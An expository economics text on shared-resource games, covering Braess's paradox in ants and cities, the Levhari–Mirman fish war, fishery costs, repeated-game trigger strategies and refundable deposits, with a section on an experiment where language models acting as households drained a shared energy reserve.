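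When a colony of the ant *Diacamma indicum* has to move, a few leaders guide their nestmates to the new nest one at a time, walking back alone for the next. In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) gave colonies two routes, each with a short narrow stretch and a long wide one. Ants going in opposite directions got in each other's way on the narrow stretches. Eight colonies moved over this network, and eight others moved over the same network with a bridge that joined the two narrow stretches.

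The move took significantly longer per ant with the bridge. The leaders divided evenly between the two routes without it, but with it they mostly chose the route made up of the two narrow stretches, which was the shortest but not the quickest. The researchers explain this with a model that involves no selfish calculation. A leader wanders until she finds the nest, most likely by the shortest way, and then 69 percent of the time she repeats a route she knows.

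The model's choices matched the ants', but this is a weak test because the researchers had estimated the 69 percent from the same ants. They also found the layout by trial and error, looking for one in which the paradox could appear, so the result shows that it can happen to ants, but not that it often does. Ants that all work for the colony can still slow it down if each one picks her own route. The paradox also occurs in mechanical systems. As Nagurney and Nagurney recount, Cohen and Horowitz showed in 1991 that a weight hanging from two linked springs can rise when someone cuts the string between them.

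### When cities close roads

If a new road can slow traffic down, closing one can speed it up, and this seems to have happened in several cities. Nagurney and Nagurney collect the best-known cases. New York closed 42nd Street on Earth Day in 1990, and traffic improved. Seoul shut one of its three main traffic tunnels for maintenance in 1999, and traffic flowed better. The city later replaced a motorway leading into its centre with a park, with the same result. In 2009 New York turned part of Broadway over to pedestrians, and traffic improved in some places.

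The oldest case, Stuttgart, comes from Walter Knödel, whose 1967 seminar inspired Braess. In Nagurney and Nagurney's account, the city built a new street to relieve the centre, but congestion got worse and improved only when the authorities closed the street again. Gisches and Rapoport give a weaker version, citing a 1970 article that relies on Knödel only for the claim that major road improvements had failed to bring the expected benefits, which can happen for many reasons other than the paradox.

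Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence mostly anecdotal. Nagurney and Nagurney note that much of it comes from the popular press and that travel times and demand are hard to measure on real roads. To establish the paradox, one would have to show that the same trips took less time after the closure. A single day on 42nd Street is not enough to show this, particularly since it was Earth Day, when some people may have left their cars at home.

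In Levinson's model, closing a harmful link makes travel faster, so more people should drive. A drop in traffic after a closure would therefore count against the paradox. Research on road closures often finds that some traffic disappears, and if the remaining cars sped up for that reason, the paradox does not explain the improvement.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from computer models. In 1981, Fisk and Pallottino found examples of the paradox in a model of Winnipeg. In 2008, Youn and colleagues found that closing some streets in a model of Boston would reduce delays. Michailidis and colleagues list Boston among the cities where observers have seen the paradox, but the 2008 study used hypothetical traffic.

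Estimates for whole cities suggest that extra roads slow the average trip only slightly. Closing roads can never save more time than optimal routing would, because optimal routing can always leave a road empty. In the five networks that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, no closure could have made the average trip more than about 4 percent faster if the number of trips had stayed the same. A closure could still help much more on a few streets, or help some drivers at the expense of others.

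## When today's use shrinks tomorrow's resource

Catching fish or grazing a pasture this year leaves less to grow back for next year, whereas today's traffic does not reduce a road's capacity tomorrow. Each unit of fishing or grazing can therefore have two external costs. It may reduce other users' returns now, as an extra car slows others on a crowded road, and it lowers everyone's later harvest.

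### The fish war

In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled the international fishing disputes of their time as a game between two countries that harvest the same stock season after season. In the model, catching fish neither lowers their price nor gets in the way of other boats, so one country's catch harms the other only by reducing later harvests.

I measure the stock so that it settles at 1 if nobody fishes. Each season starts with a stock of x. The users make their catches and leave a stock of y, which grows to y^α by the next season, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, leaving 0.25 gives a stock of 0.5. A user's payoff from a catch c is log c, so a 1 percent larger catch is always worth the same amount, which I count as one point. A payoff one season later counts δ times as much. Each user decides how much to catch based only on the current stock,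 not on who caught what in the past.

Suppose for now that every user catches a fixed fraction of the stock. If the stock is 1 percent larger, each user's catch is also 1 percent larger, which is worth one point. The users also leave 1 percent more fish, but these grow into a stock only α percent larger next season, which is worth αδ points today. The season after that adds (αδ)² points, and the whole series sums to 1/(1 − αδ).

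Leaving 1 percent more fish in the water is therefore worth k = αδ/(1 − αδ) points to a user, and catching 1 percent more is worth one point. One fish is 1/c of his catch and 1/y of the fish left. At his best catch, the gain from taking one more fish equals the loss, so 1/c = k/y, or

y = kc

A user does best when k fish stay in the water for every fish he catches himself. The other users' catches do not appear in this rule, although they too depend on the fish left. A sole owner divides the stock into one part caught and k parts left, so he leaves the fraction k/(1 + k), which equals αδ. With N users there are N parts caught and still only k parts left, so the fraction left is

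αδ/(N − (N − 1)αδ)

The stock stops changing when the fish left after the catch grow back to their previous level. With α = 0.5, this happens when the stock equals s, the fraction left. The lasting catch is then s(1 − s), the same hump-shaped curve as in the commons game, and is largest when s is 1/2. The table uses α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95.

| Users | Fraction left each season, and long-run stock | Long-run total catch | Share of the largest lasting catch |
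|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.249 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.214 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.130 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 30% |

The users do not notice the loss at first. If two users take over a stock that a sole owner has kept at 0.475, together they catch 0.327 in their first season, compared with the owner's 0.249 a season. They still catch more than the owner did in the second season, but less from the third season on.

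Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007), in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, prove that an extra user raises the total fraction caught in this game and in any game of this type with a single equilibrium in which all users catch the same fixed fraction. They also let growth vary by chance and find that this makes no difference to the fish war, a result that holds only for logarithmic utility. Users who dislike uneven catches more than a logarithm implies catch less when growth is uncertain, and users who dislike them less catch more.

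### Impatience and incentives can look alike

A sole owner also runs the stock down if he cares little about the future. With α = 0.5, an owner whose discount factor is 0.62 leaves about 0.31 of the stock each season, as do two users with a discount factor of 0.95. Someone who saw only the stock therefore could not tell whether it had one owner or two users.

However, more patience would end the owner's overfishing but not the rivals'. If the owner and the rivals all valued next season's catch almost as highly as this season's, a single owner would leave half the stock, two rivals would leave a third between them, and five would leave a sixth.

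Patience helps so little because the other users catch part of whatever a patient user leaves. When there are two users, each takes 34 percent of any extra fish in next season's stock. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, remove this reaction by having both users commit at the start to a complete, fixed schedule of catches. Neither user then catches more when the other leaves a fish, and the equilibrium is the social optimum.

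Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask users for such schedules and hold them to these. They expect this to need less monitoring than catch quotas, since no user gains by breaking his schedule alone. But they assume that the stock grows exactly as predicted, and their scheme works badly after a bad season. If the users in the example are committed to a total catch of 0.249 and the stock starts 1 percent below 0.475, it shrinks a little more each season until, after 43 seasons, it is too small to supply the catch. Users who watched the stock would have cut back long before then.

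Users can also do better without a regulator if they remember one another's past catches and punish overfishing, as Cave (1987) showed for the fish war in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*.

### What decides whether the stock survives

The stock in the fish war never dies out, because a tiny stock multiplies enormously. With α = 0.5, leaving 0.0001 gives a stock of 0.01, a hundred times as much. To allow for extinction, Amir and Nannerup follow Levhari and Mirman in a second version of the game, where each fish left becomes 1 + g fish, however many there are. (Their paper prints the stock's growth factors for the optimum and for competing users the wrong way round.)

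Setting α to 1 in the formula for N users gives a simple rule for this version. Let i = 1/δ − 1 be the users' discount rate, the extra return they require to wait a season. The stock lasts only if

g > N × i

With δ = 0.95, the discount rate is 5.3 percent. A stock that grows 4 percent a season dies out even under a sole owner, because he is too impatient to wait for it to grow. A stock that grows 8 percent survives under a sole owner but dies out under two users, who need growth of 10.5 percent to sustain it. Five users need 26 percent. With N users, extinction is due to impatience alone when growth is below 5.3 percent, and to competition when growth is between 5.3 percent and N times that rate.

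No real stock can keep growing at a constant rate, but explicit solutions are harder to find when growth levels off. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) derives them for three kinds of growth, including logistic growth, which is fastest at half the maximum stock. In its model, the stock can also move between places, including reserves where nobody fishes.

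Patience, growth and the number of users do not always determine the outcome, because a game can have several equilibria. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) gives an example in which users whose catch depends only on the current stock leave more fish than is optimal. This can happen if each user plans to fish lightly while the stock is high and to catch as much as possible once it falls below some level. Nobody then wants to push it below that level, even if a somewhat lower stock would be better for everyone. Dutta and Sundaram also prove that the users' payoffs always fall short of the best possible, even when competition does not deplete the stock.

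Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, finds infinitely many equilibria in a similar model if the resource is productive enough. All of them involve overuse, but in some the stock stays close to its best level for an arbitrarily long time. If there are enough users, fishing as hard as possible is also an equilibrium.

Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, prove that almost any path of a resource, whether it leads to ruin or recovery or fluctuates chaotically, is an equilibrium of some shared-resource game. They choose the game to fit the path, so the result is weaker than it sounds. One of their chaotic examples requires a discount factor of about 0.011, which means its users care almost nothing about the next period. The theorem shows that we cannot predict what will happen to a resource from common ownership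 alone, but it does not show that a given fishery could follow any path.

A resource can also survive without being used well. Akao and Sorger cite a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which competing users preserve a stock that they would run down to nothing if they cooperated to maximize their joint payoff.

### When fishing costs money

Catching fish is free in the fish war. If it costs money, fishing becomes unprofitable once the stock is thin, which protects the stock but not the rent. Diekert describes a standard fishery model with this feature, in which a day at sea brings in more fish when the stock is larger.

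Suppose a day's fishing costs a skipper 3 and brings in a catch worth 10S, where S is the stock as a fraction of its natural size. Fishing breaks even when S is 0.3. Suppose also that the stock's growth in a season is worth 1,000 × S(1 − S). A sole owner who valued future profit as much as present profit would keep the stock at 0.65 and fish 35 days a season, for a profit of 122.5.

Now suppose two equal skippers share the fishery. As long as the stock is above 0.3, a day at sea is profitable, and a skipper who stays in port leaves that profit to his rival. So they fish the stock down to 0.3, where they earn no profit. Keeping it there takes 70 days of fishing a season between them, twice as many as the owner fished, and yields a smaller catch.

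Two users kept 89 percent of the optimum in the commons game, where a user who took more immediately lowered the return on his own use. In Diekert's model, an extra day at sea reduces the stock only gradually, so neither skipper has a reason to hold back today. They lose everything only if they have enough boats. If the two could manage only 60 days a season between them, the stock would settle at 0.4 and they would earn 60.

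Skippers do better when their costs differ. If the second skipper's costs are 5 a day, he breaks even at a stock of 0.5 and leaves the fishery at that point. The first skipper gains nothing by fishing the stock down further, but if he lets it recover, his rival will return. He therefore holds it at 0.5 and earns 100, which is 82 percent of what he would earn if the rival could not return.

A third skipper with costs of 3.5 would spoil this. The two lower-cost skippers would keep fishing after the highest-cost one had left, until the stock reached 0.35, and the lowest-cost skipper would then earn only 32.5. His rent depends on his cost advantage over the next-lowest-cost skipper, and it shrinks as more skippers with costs close to his arrive.

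### Cycles of use and recovery

The users described so far work out the future consequences of their catches. In a model that Joshua Weitz and colleagues published in 2016, people instead gradually switch to whichever behaviour currently has the higher payoff. Heavy use always has the higher payoff when the resource is plentiful, but restraint may have it when the resource is depleted, for example because of a subsidy. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) restates the conditions under which such a resource lasts, collapses or cycles.

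Suppose that people meet in pairs, and that the resource recovers whenever more than half of them show restraint. When the resource is full, heavy use earns 2 more than restraint if the partner shows restraint, and 1 more if the partner is a heavy user. When it is depleted, restraint earns b more than heavy use if the partner shows restraint, and 1 more if the partner is a heavy user. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of those in the full and depleted states.

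| Reward b for restraint among the restrained, when the resource is depleted | What happens to the resource |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | It collapses |
| 0 | It settles at 25% of its full level |
| 1 | It settles at 40% |
| Above 2 | It swings between nearly full and nearly gone |

Raising b from 1 to 3 makes restraint more rewarding and the resource less stable. With b = 3, restraint in a depleted state is most rewarding when most others already restrain themselves. Restraint therefore spreads slowly at first, and the resource runs down far. Then restraint spreads fast, and almost everybody is holding back by the time the resource recovers. The recovery makes heavy use rewarding again. The swings keep widening, and the resource stays near zero for longer each time. It always recovers in the model, but a real stock that small might not survive a bad year.

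Use also rose and fell in the Indiana experiments, although the pool reset each round. In Weitz's model, the swings arise because the state of the resource carries over from one moment to the next and changes which behaviour has the higher payoff.

Vahmian and Paarporn extend the model to several populations that share one resource, such as countries that share a sea. One population has a policy that would preserve the resource if no other population used it. In the others, which they call greedy, heavy use always gives a higher payoff than light use, and each population has a leader who decides how heavy the use may be. Each leader tries to maximize the product of the population's take and the long-run level of the resource.

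If the resource survives at all, there is one equilibrium in which all the greedy populations take the same amount. The resource settles above zero, however many greedy populations there are, if members of the responsible population still gain from restraint when the resource is depleted and all the other members are restrained. Otherwise, it dwindles towards zero as the number of greedy populations grows. In numerical examples, a reward of 0.8 keeps the resource at about 28 percent of its full level, and a reward of 0.2 lets it fall towards 9 percent.

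That protection is fragile. As the number of greedy populations grows, their total take rises towards the most that the responsible population can replace when all its members hold back, and any more would make the resource collapse. The model's leaders know exactly where this limit is, but few real governments do. The model also has infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is lost and no single leader could save it by cutting back, because the others take too much.

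### Four language models and an energy reserve

In July 2026 an experiment with language models raised the question of whether users who drain a resource do so because of their incentives or because they are short-sighted. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of the same model act as households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. (An earlier simulation called GovSim had found that most groups of language models fail to preserve a shared resource.)

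Together the households need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve, which holds 60 and starts half full. The reserve refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty. Each household can switch off up to 3 of the 10 kilowatt-hours it uses at night, and any demand the reserve can't meet comes from the grid at a high price. Each model gets instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts and a warning that heavy drawing lowers everyone's future capacity, but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The models cannot communicate or see one another's choices, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

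The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refills. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level, where 0 means the reserve never fell below it. It compares three models, with ten runs each, against calculations for self-interested users with different levels of patience.

| Demand relative to the fastest refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested users, δ = 0.95 | Self-interested users, δ = 0.90 |
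|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.356 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 | 0.582 |

All three models overdrew the reserve once demand exceeded the fastest refill. When demand was 1.2 times the fastest refill, they had nearly emptied the reserve by the end of 29 of the 30 runs. The depletion then hurt the models themselves, since at least 93 percent of the grid electricity they used came in the last 12 rounds.

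They could have avoided this if each household had switched off roughly half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 it could spare, because at that ratio nightly demand exceeds the fastest refill by only 1.8 kilowatt-hours. In the researchers' calculations, self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.94 or more preserve the reserve in every main setting, while those with 0.90 drain it about as badly as Grok did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone did not cause the depletion, and that the models behaved like "impatient optimisers".

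In the calculations, a planner choosing for all four households would keep the reserve even with a discount factor of 0.90, so that much impatience alone does not deplete it. The users who drain it are both impatient and competing with one another.

The result for patient users is also weaker than it looks. Each calculated user picks fractions, such as how much of his unmet demand to draw, and keeps them for the whole run whatever the state of the reserve. This is close to the advance commitment that removes overuse from the fish war. A user who leaves energy in the reserve need not worry that the others will respond by taking more. If they could respond, even patient users might overdraw. The search also stops once no user can gain more than about 5 percent by changing his fractions, so it finds only approximate equilibria. Both limits, which the researchers acknowledge, bear directly on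 the claim that self-interest was not enough.

Raising the reasoning effort at a ratio of 1.2 cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help the other two models. Extra reasoning doesn't change the payoffs, so poor planning probably caused much of Gemini's overuse. For the other two, the experiment does not show whether the cause was poor planning, a failure to coordinate, or a poor grasp of how the reserve refills. Two of the three models are small and cheap, and each played only against copies of itself under a single prompt.

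A direct test would put one model in charge of all four households. If it also drained the reserve, competition could not be the cause of the failure. If it kept the reserve, the cause would be the separate households' incentives or their inability to coordinate.

The same test works for people, because a player who has a regrowing resource to himself bears the whole loss from taking too much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite three laboratory studies of such resources, by Somasse, Smith and Chapman (2018), Vespa (2020) and Djiguemde and colleagues (2022), which compare players' choices with both the group's best outcome and the self-interested equilibrium. If a group takes more than the equilibrium amount, its incentives don't explain the excess. Walker and Gardner's players, for example, did not settle at the safe equilibrium of their destructible pool.

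## When repeated play makes restraint stable

Herders who graze the same pasture every season can respond this year to what the others did last year. They can therefore threaten to stop limiting their own grazing if anyone overuses the grass, a threat they could not make in a game that lasts one round. A game that the same players play over and over is called a repeated game, and a plan that punishes defection is called a trigger strategy.

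### The patience a threat needs

The harshest common trigger strategy, the grim trigger, is to hold back until somebody defects and to overuse for ever after that. Let R be what a user earns in a round when everyone holds back, D what he earns in the round when he alone defects, and E what he earns when everyone overuses, as in the one-round equilibrium. Holding back for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which sums to R/(1 − δ). A defector gets D once and E in every later round, which is worth D + δE/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

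δ ≥ (D − R)/(D − E)

In Anna and Ben's table, a herder earns 10 when both hold back, 11 when he alone adds an animal and 8 when both add one. The threshold is (11 − 10)/(11 − 8), or a third. If Anna gives next season's payoff more than a third of the weight of this season's, she does better by holding back, provided she expects Ben to follow the same strategy. They would carry out the threat, because once Anna expects Ben to add an animal every season, adding one is also her best reply.

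Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015) give the same condition in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, a survey about radio devices that share the airwaves. They note that δ can also stand for the chance of another round. A herder who would weight next season at 0.95, but sees a one-in-five chance that someone will sell the pasture first, has a discount factor of only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

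On the yes-or-no pasture, with gain b, damage c and N herders, a herder gets 0 if nobody adds an animal, b − c/N if he alone does, and b − c if everybody does. The threshold is therefore

(b − c/N)/(c − c/N)

For ten herders with b = 1 and c = 2, the minimum δ is 0.44. It rises towards b/c, or 0.5 here, as the group grows, so even a thousand herders need only moderate patience. Herders need much more patience if the animals do little harm. With c = 1.1, ten herders need a δ of 0.90, because universal overuse would leave each of them only 0.1 a season worse off, which makes it a weak threat.

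### Why numbers matter more when users choose amounts

In the commons game, where a user who takes x_i earns x_i(1 − X), each of N users takes 1/(2N) at the optimum and earns 1/(4N). A defector takes half of what the others leave, which comes to (N + 1)/(4N), and earns the square of that amount. In the one-round equilibrium everyone earns 1/(N + 1)². Putting these three payoffs into the formula gives

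δ ≥ (N + 1)²/(N² + 6N + 1)

| Users | Earned when all hold back | Earned by a lone defector | Earned when all overuse | δ needed in the commons game | δ needed on the yes-or-no pasture (b = 1, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.53 | None: adding brings no gain |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.028 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.064 | 0.0001 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

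A herder on the yes-or-no pasture can add one animal however many neighbours he has. Defecting never gains him more than b, and each later season of universal overuse lowers his payoff by c − b, whatever the size of the group. In the commons game, every newcomer shrinks the share that a restrained user may take, while the amount a defector can take hardly changes. With a hundred users, a defector raises his use about fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.25. He earns 0.064 in that round and can lose at most 0.0025 in any later round.

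Defecting multiplies a user's payoff by (N + 1)²/(4N), the price of anarchy in this game, and universal overuse divides it by the same number. The condition therefore holds exactly when the users' discount rate per round does not exceed the share of the optimal payoff they would get under universal overuse. Ten users would get 33 percent, so they can sustain restraint at any discount rate up to 33 percent. A hundred users would get 4 percent, so they can sustain it only at rates up to 4 percent.

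A fisher can increase his fishing fiftyfold only if he has many idle boats. If no user can more than double his restrained use, a hundred users need a δ of only about 0.50 instead of 0.96. For this reason, Hannesson's *Cooperative Equilibria in Fisheries* links the gains from defecting to a fishery's spare capacity.

*Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson, 1997) models countries sharing a fish stock that regrows. A country can defect by fishing the stock down in one season until fishing is no longer profitable. The other countries notice after that season and fish just as hard from then on. If the stock can grow by at most 20 percent a season and fishing costs are low, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint among at most two countries at a discount factor of 0.9, three at 0.95 and fifteen at 0.99.

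Raising the stock's growth rate from 20 to 50 percent roughly doubles the number of countries that can sustain restraint, because permanent overfishing then forgoes more growth, while a defector gains from only a single haul. Higher fishing costs also increase the number, since fishing becomes unprofitable while more of the stock is left. But if one country fishes slightly more cheaply than the rest, the number can drop to little more than two, because that country would have part of the depleted fishery to itself and so would lose less if restraint broke down.

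Hannesson concludes that a few neighbouring states could keep such an agreement at realistic discount rates, but is much more pessimistic about the high seas, where new fleets can arrive. That seems right, though the estimate for neighbours may even be too pessimistic if their fleets have little spare capacity, since few countries could deplete a large stock alone in one season.

### Taking turns on a crowded resource

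Restraint can mean that some users stay out entirely, rather than that everyone uses a little. Suppose three users can each enter a resource or stay out, and staying out earns nothing. A user who enters alone earns 6. If two enter, each earns 2, and if all three do, they earn nothing. Entering is weakly dominant, since a user who enters earns more than by staying out if at most one other user enters, and the same if both others do. Yet the total is highest, at 6, when only one user enters.

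The three can share that 6 by taking turns. The user most tempted to break the rotation is the one who has just had his turn, since he must wait two rounds for the next. His place in the rotation is worth 6δ²/(1 − δ³). If he enters now he earns 2, and then nothing if the others respond by entering in every round. Waiting is better if

3δ² ≥ 1 − δ³

which holds when δ is above about 0.53.

In 2005, *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, reported an experiment on whether people discover turn-taking. Twenty-four pairs chose between a freeway and a side road for at least 300 rounds. If both players took the freeway, each earned 0. If they split up, the one on the freeway earned 300 points and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200. The freeway was a dominant strategy, but players who took turns using it would each average 100 points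 per round.

In the first 50 rounds, most players earned close to nothing. By the last 50, many were earning about 100, and 17 of the 24 pairs had settled into stable alternation. A lack of patience can't explain why the other seven failed, because alternation in this game is stable for any δ above a third. To start alternating, one player had to lose 100 points in the hope that the other would understand the offer and return it. Partners often didn't at first, and many early exchanges broke down. If a partner skipped his turn on the side road, a player could punish him by taking the freeway too. In one pair, however, the exploited player kept alternating while the other collected extra points.

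Helbing and colleagues found that pairs tended to discover alternation by chance, so people who rarely changed roads rarely found it. They estimate that two players who each switch in a fifth of the rounds should happen to swap roads about once in 50 rounds. With four players switching at that rate, a swap between two pairs should happen about once in 1,700 rounds. Four-person groups did take longer, but groups formed from two pairs who had already learned to alternate cooperated quickly, so lack of experience was a bigger obstacle than group size.

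Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The instructions mentioned that an average of 100 points was possible with "variable, situation-dependent decisions", and this hint raised the rate of switching by 75 percent. Also, a player who alternated perfectly for 300 rounds earned only about 3 euros, so exploring cost very little.

### When everyone knows the last round

Herders can deter overgrazing by threatening to punish it only if there is a later season in which to carry out the threat. If ten herders know in advance which season will be their last, each adds an animal in that season because nobody can punish them afterward. Nothing they do in the season before can then affect the last one, so they add an animal in that season too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, however patient the herders are.

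The argument depends on the final round having only one equilibrium. If it has several, the players can reward restraint by choosing a good one at the end. In the game of 6, 2 and 0, any two users entering while the third stays out is an equilibrium, because the third would earn nothing by joining them. The three can rotate until three rounds remain and then let two enter each time, leaving out a different user in each round. Anyone who broke the rotation earlier stays out for all three. He loses up to 4 for a gain of 2, so patient users keep to the rotation until the last three rounds.

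*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for the remaining rounds and for games with a single equilibrium. After each round, every player can voluntarily deposit money with a neutral intermediary. The intermediary returns the money when the game ends, but the first player to defect or skip a payment forfeits theirs.

Suppose the ten herders have two seasons left and a discount factor of 0.9. Let each own a cow worth 1, so that no payoff is negative. A herder then earns 1 in a season if all hold back, 1.8 if he alone adds an animal, and 0 if everybody does. After the first season each deposits 0.8, which he gets back if he holds back in the last season. Holding back then earns him 1 plus the refund of 0.8, which equals the 1.8 he could get by defecting. In the first season, keeping to the plan is worth 1 − 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.82, compared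 with 1.8 for defecting. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium in both seasons, and each herder's only loss is the delay in getting back his 0.8.

The refund can't be any smaller, because it has to match the temptation to overuse the resource in the last round. Salizzoni and colleagues calculate that two or three rounds are enough for most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas from earlier research. They also prove that if the threat of permanent overuse can sustain a plan with some margin to spare in an endless game, deposits can sustain the same plan in a game with a known end, provided the game is long enough. This works because small regular payments cost a player a limited amount in present value however long the game lasts, while the sum the player stands to lose keeps growing.

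Their congestion example is a rotation like the one above. Suppose Clara, Dan and Eve take turns for ten rounds in the game of 6, 2 and 0, with δ at 0.9 and Clara going first. Clara also has the last turn, so she needs no deposit. Eve's last turn is round 9, and she could gain 2 by entering in round 10, so she needs a refund of 2. Dan's last turn is round 8, so he is already tempted to enter in round 9. His refund is then a round away, so it has to be 2/0.9, or about 2.22.

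Neither Eve nor Dan would pay the whole sum on the last turn, because the money would come back later without interest and, with no turns left, they would lose nothing by refusing. They each need an earlier stake that they would forfeit by refusing. It is enough for Eve to pay 0.20 in round 6 and 1.80 in round 9, and for Dan to pay 0.42 in round 5 and 1.80 in round 8. The delay costs Dan about 2 percent of his earnings and Eve about 1 percent. In Salizzoni and colleagues' three-player example, too, one player needs no deposit and the other two lose a negligible amount. Only deposits preserve the rotation to the end, but patient users can rotate without them until three rounds remain. Salizzoni and colleagues therefore go too far in counting the congestion game among those where cooperation cannot emerge without deposits if the end is known.

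The scheme depends heavily on the intermediary, who must see what every player does, keep the money safe and apply a fixed refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the need for commitment to the intermediary without removing it. The old equilibrium also remains, because a herder who expects the others to add animals and pay no deposits gains nothing by paying alone.

### Defections that nobody sees

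The patience thresholds apply when everyone sees a defection immediately. If the others take k rounds to notice, the defector collects D for k rounds, and δ must be at least the k-th root of the old threshold. For the ten herders, a delay of two seasons raises the threshold from 0.44 to 0.67, and a delay of four raises it to 0.82. If overuse may never be noticed, the users need even more patience.

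Fishermen often can't see one another's catches but can see when the stock is lower than it should be. They then know that someone has cheated but not who, so they can't single out the cheater for punishment. Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperation in the commons with unobservable actions*, show that restraint can still be an equilibrium in a model of this kind, under conditions on the discount rate, the stock's growth, the price of the catch and the number of users. In that equilibrium, users respond to cheating with harsh punishment, then forgive.

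Forgiveness matters more when users make mistakes. Hoang and colleagues distinguish errors in seeing what others did from errors in carrying out one's own plan. A fisher who mistakes a bad year for cheating makes the first kind of error, and a herder whose cow gets through a broken fence makes the second. Under the grim trigger, a single error of either kind ends restraint permanently, so if each round has a 5 percent chance of an error, restraint lasts 20 rounds on average. One remedy Hoang and colleagues list is "generosity", which means letting some apparent defections pass.

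Users can also punish for a limited time. For the ten herders, one season in which everyone adds an animal is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 0.8. Ten users of the commons game need four seasons of overuse when δ is 0.95. A hundred users can't deter defection at that δ even with a permanent punishment, and they need thirty seasons when δ is 0.99. A short punishment limits the damage from a mistake, but only small groups can rely on one.

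### Threats that hurt the people who make them

Under the grim trigger, users punish a defector by overusing the resource forever. With ten users in the commons game, each then earns 0.008 a round instead of 0.025. Diekert objects that the threat is therefore not credible, which is partly right. No user gains by holding back while the others overuse, so each would carry out the threat if they expected the rest to do so. But they would all gain by forgiving the defector and starting again, and a user who expects this has no reason to fear the threat.

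Polasky, Tarui and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons*, designed a punishment for a regrowing resource that avoids this. In the previous section's fishery, where fishing broke even at a stock of 0.3, it would work in two phases. After a defection, the stock falls below 0.3 and the defector has to keep fishing there at a loss. At a stock of 0.2, for example, each day costs him 3 and earns him 2. Then everyone stops fishing until the stock has recovered, and all of them, including the defector, return to the best level of use.

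The defector accepts these losses because profitable cooperation resumes afterwards. Salizzoni and colleagues explain that the losses are just large enough to make his whole future worth zero at the start of the punishment. No harsher penalty would work, since he could always leave the fishery and earn exactly zero. According to Diekert, the other users have no reason to end the punishment early, and the scheme works if the gains from cooperation are large enough, there are not too many users, and they don't discount the future too heavily. Polasky and colleagues say that such behaviour matches observations from experiments and real commons. But a fishing community would find it odd to order a cheat to keep fishing, and it would have to set his losses exactly. A fine paid out of his later earnings would have much the same effect, though somebody would have to collect it.

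Some punishments don't reduce the punishers' payoffs. In the game of 6, 2 and 0, two users can respond to a defector by both entering in every round. If he stays out, each of them earns 2 a round, the same as their average under the rotation. The defector gets nothing whether or not he enters, so he can still enter to lower their payoffs without lowering his own.

Deposits can also make milder threats work. Salizzoni and colleagues model a group of eight who contribute to a shared fund. When one member defects by withholding his contribution, some of the others keep contributing so that the whole project doesn't fail. The defector still benefits from their contributions, so the refund he stands to lose has to be larger to deter him.

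Cave also asked which agreements in the fish war would survive if the countries could renegotiate them after a defection. He concluded that repeated or severe defections narrow the range of agreements they can still reach.

### Too many equilibria

Patient users can sustain many outcomes besides the social optimum. According to folk theorems, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough. In a common version stated by Hoang and colleagues, such players can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each of them more than the one-round equilibrium does. They do this by threatening to return permanently to that equilibrium if anyone deviates.

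The ten herders could, for example, let two herders add an animal every season while the other eight hold back. The total damage is 4, so each of the eight loses 0.4 a season and each of the two gains 0.6. The eight would lose 1 each if everyone added an animal, so they will keep holding back if δ is at least 0.57. With four herders adding animals, the other six would hold back if δ were at least 0.8. Everyone adding an animal every season is also an equilibrium for any δ.

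The folk theorems show that overuse is no longer the only possible outcome, but they don't establish which outcome the users will reach. This weakens the argument for trusting repetition alone, especially in large groups, where people must settle on the same arrangement without having agreed on it. In Helbing and colleagues' experiments, many pairs took hundreds of rounds to find the single obvious solution to a simple game.

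### When only some of the users agree

A threat may sustain restraint among a few users even when it can't among all. Whether a smaller group gains from restraint depends on how the outsiders react. In the pasture game where each herder either adds one animal or doesn't, the outsiders have already added theirs and can't react, so six of the ten herders could gain by holding back together.

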